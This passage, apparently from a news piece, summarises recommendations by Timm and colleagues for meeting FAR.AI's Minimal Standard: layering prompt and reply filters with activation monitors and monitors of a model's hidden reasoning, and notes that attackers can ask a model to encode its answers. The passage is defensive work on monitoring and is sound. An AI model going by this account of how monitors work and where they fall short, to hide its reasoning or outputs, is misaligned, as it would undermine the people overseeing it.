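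FAR.AI's accompanying Minimal Standard lists attacks that a model should withstand but doesn't require particular monitors. To meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend layering separate filters for prompts and replies with activation monitors and monitors that read the policy model's reasoning, which it writes before answering and which users often can't see. The filters should be able to decode common ciphers and take earlier turns into account.

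A monitor that reads the policy model's reasoning could help catch disguised replies. An attacker can tell the model to encode its answer, but the model doesn't have to follow the user's style instructions when it reasons, so it may still plan in plain language. Timm and colleagues don't measure how often such a monitor catches what the others miss. Their recommendations don't include a perplexity filter.
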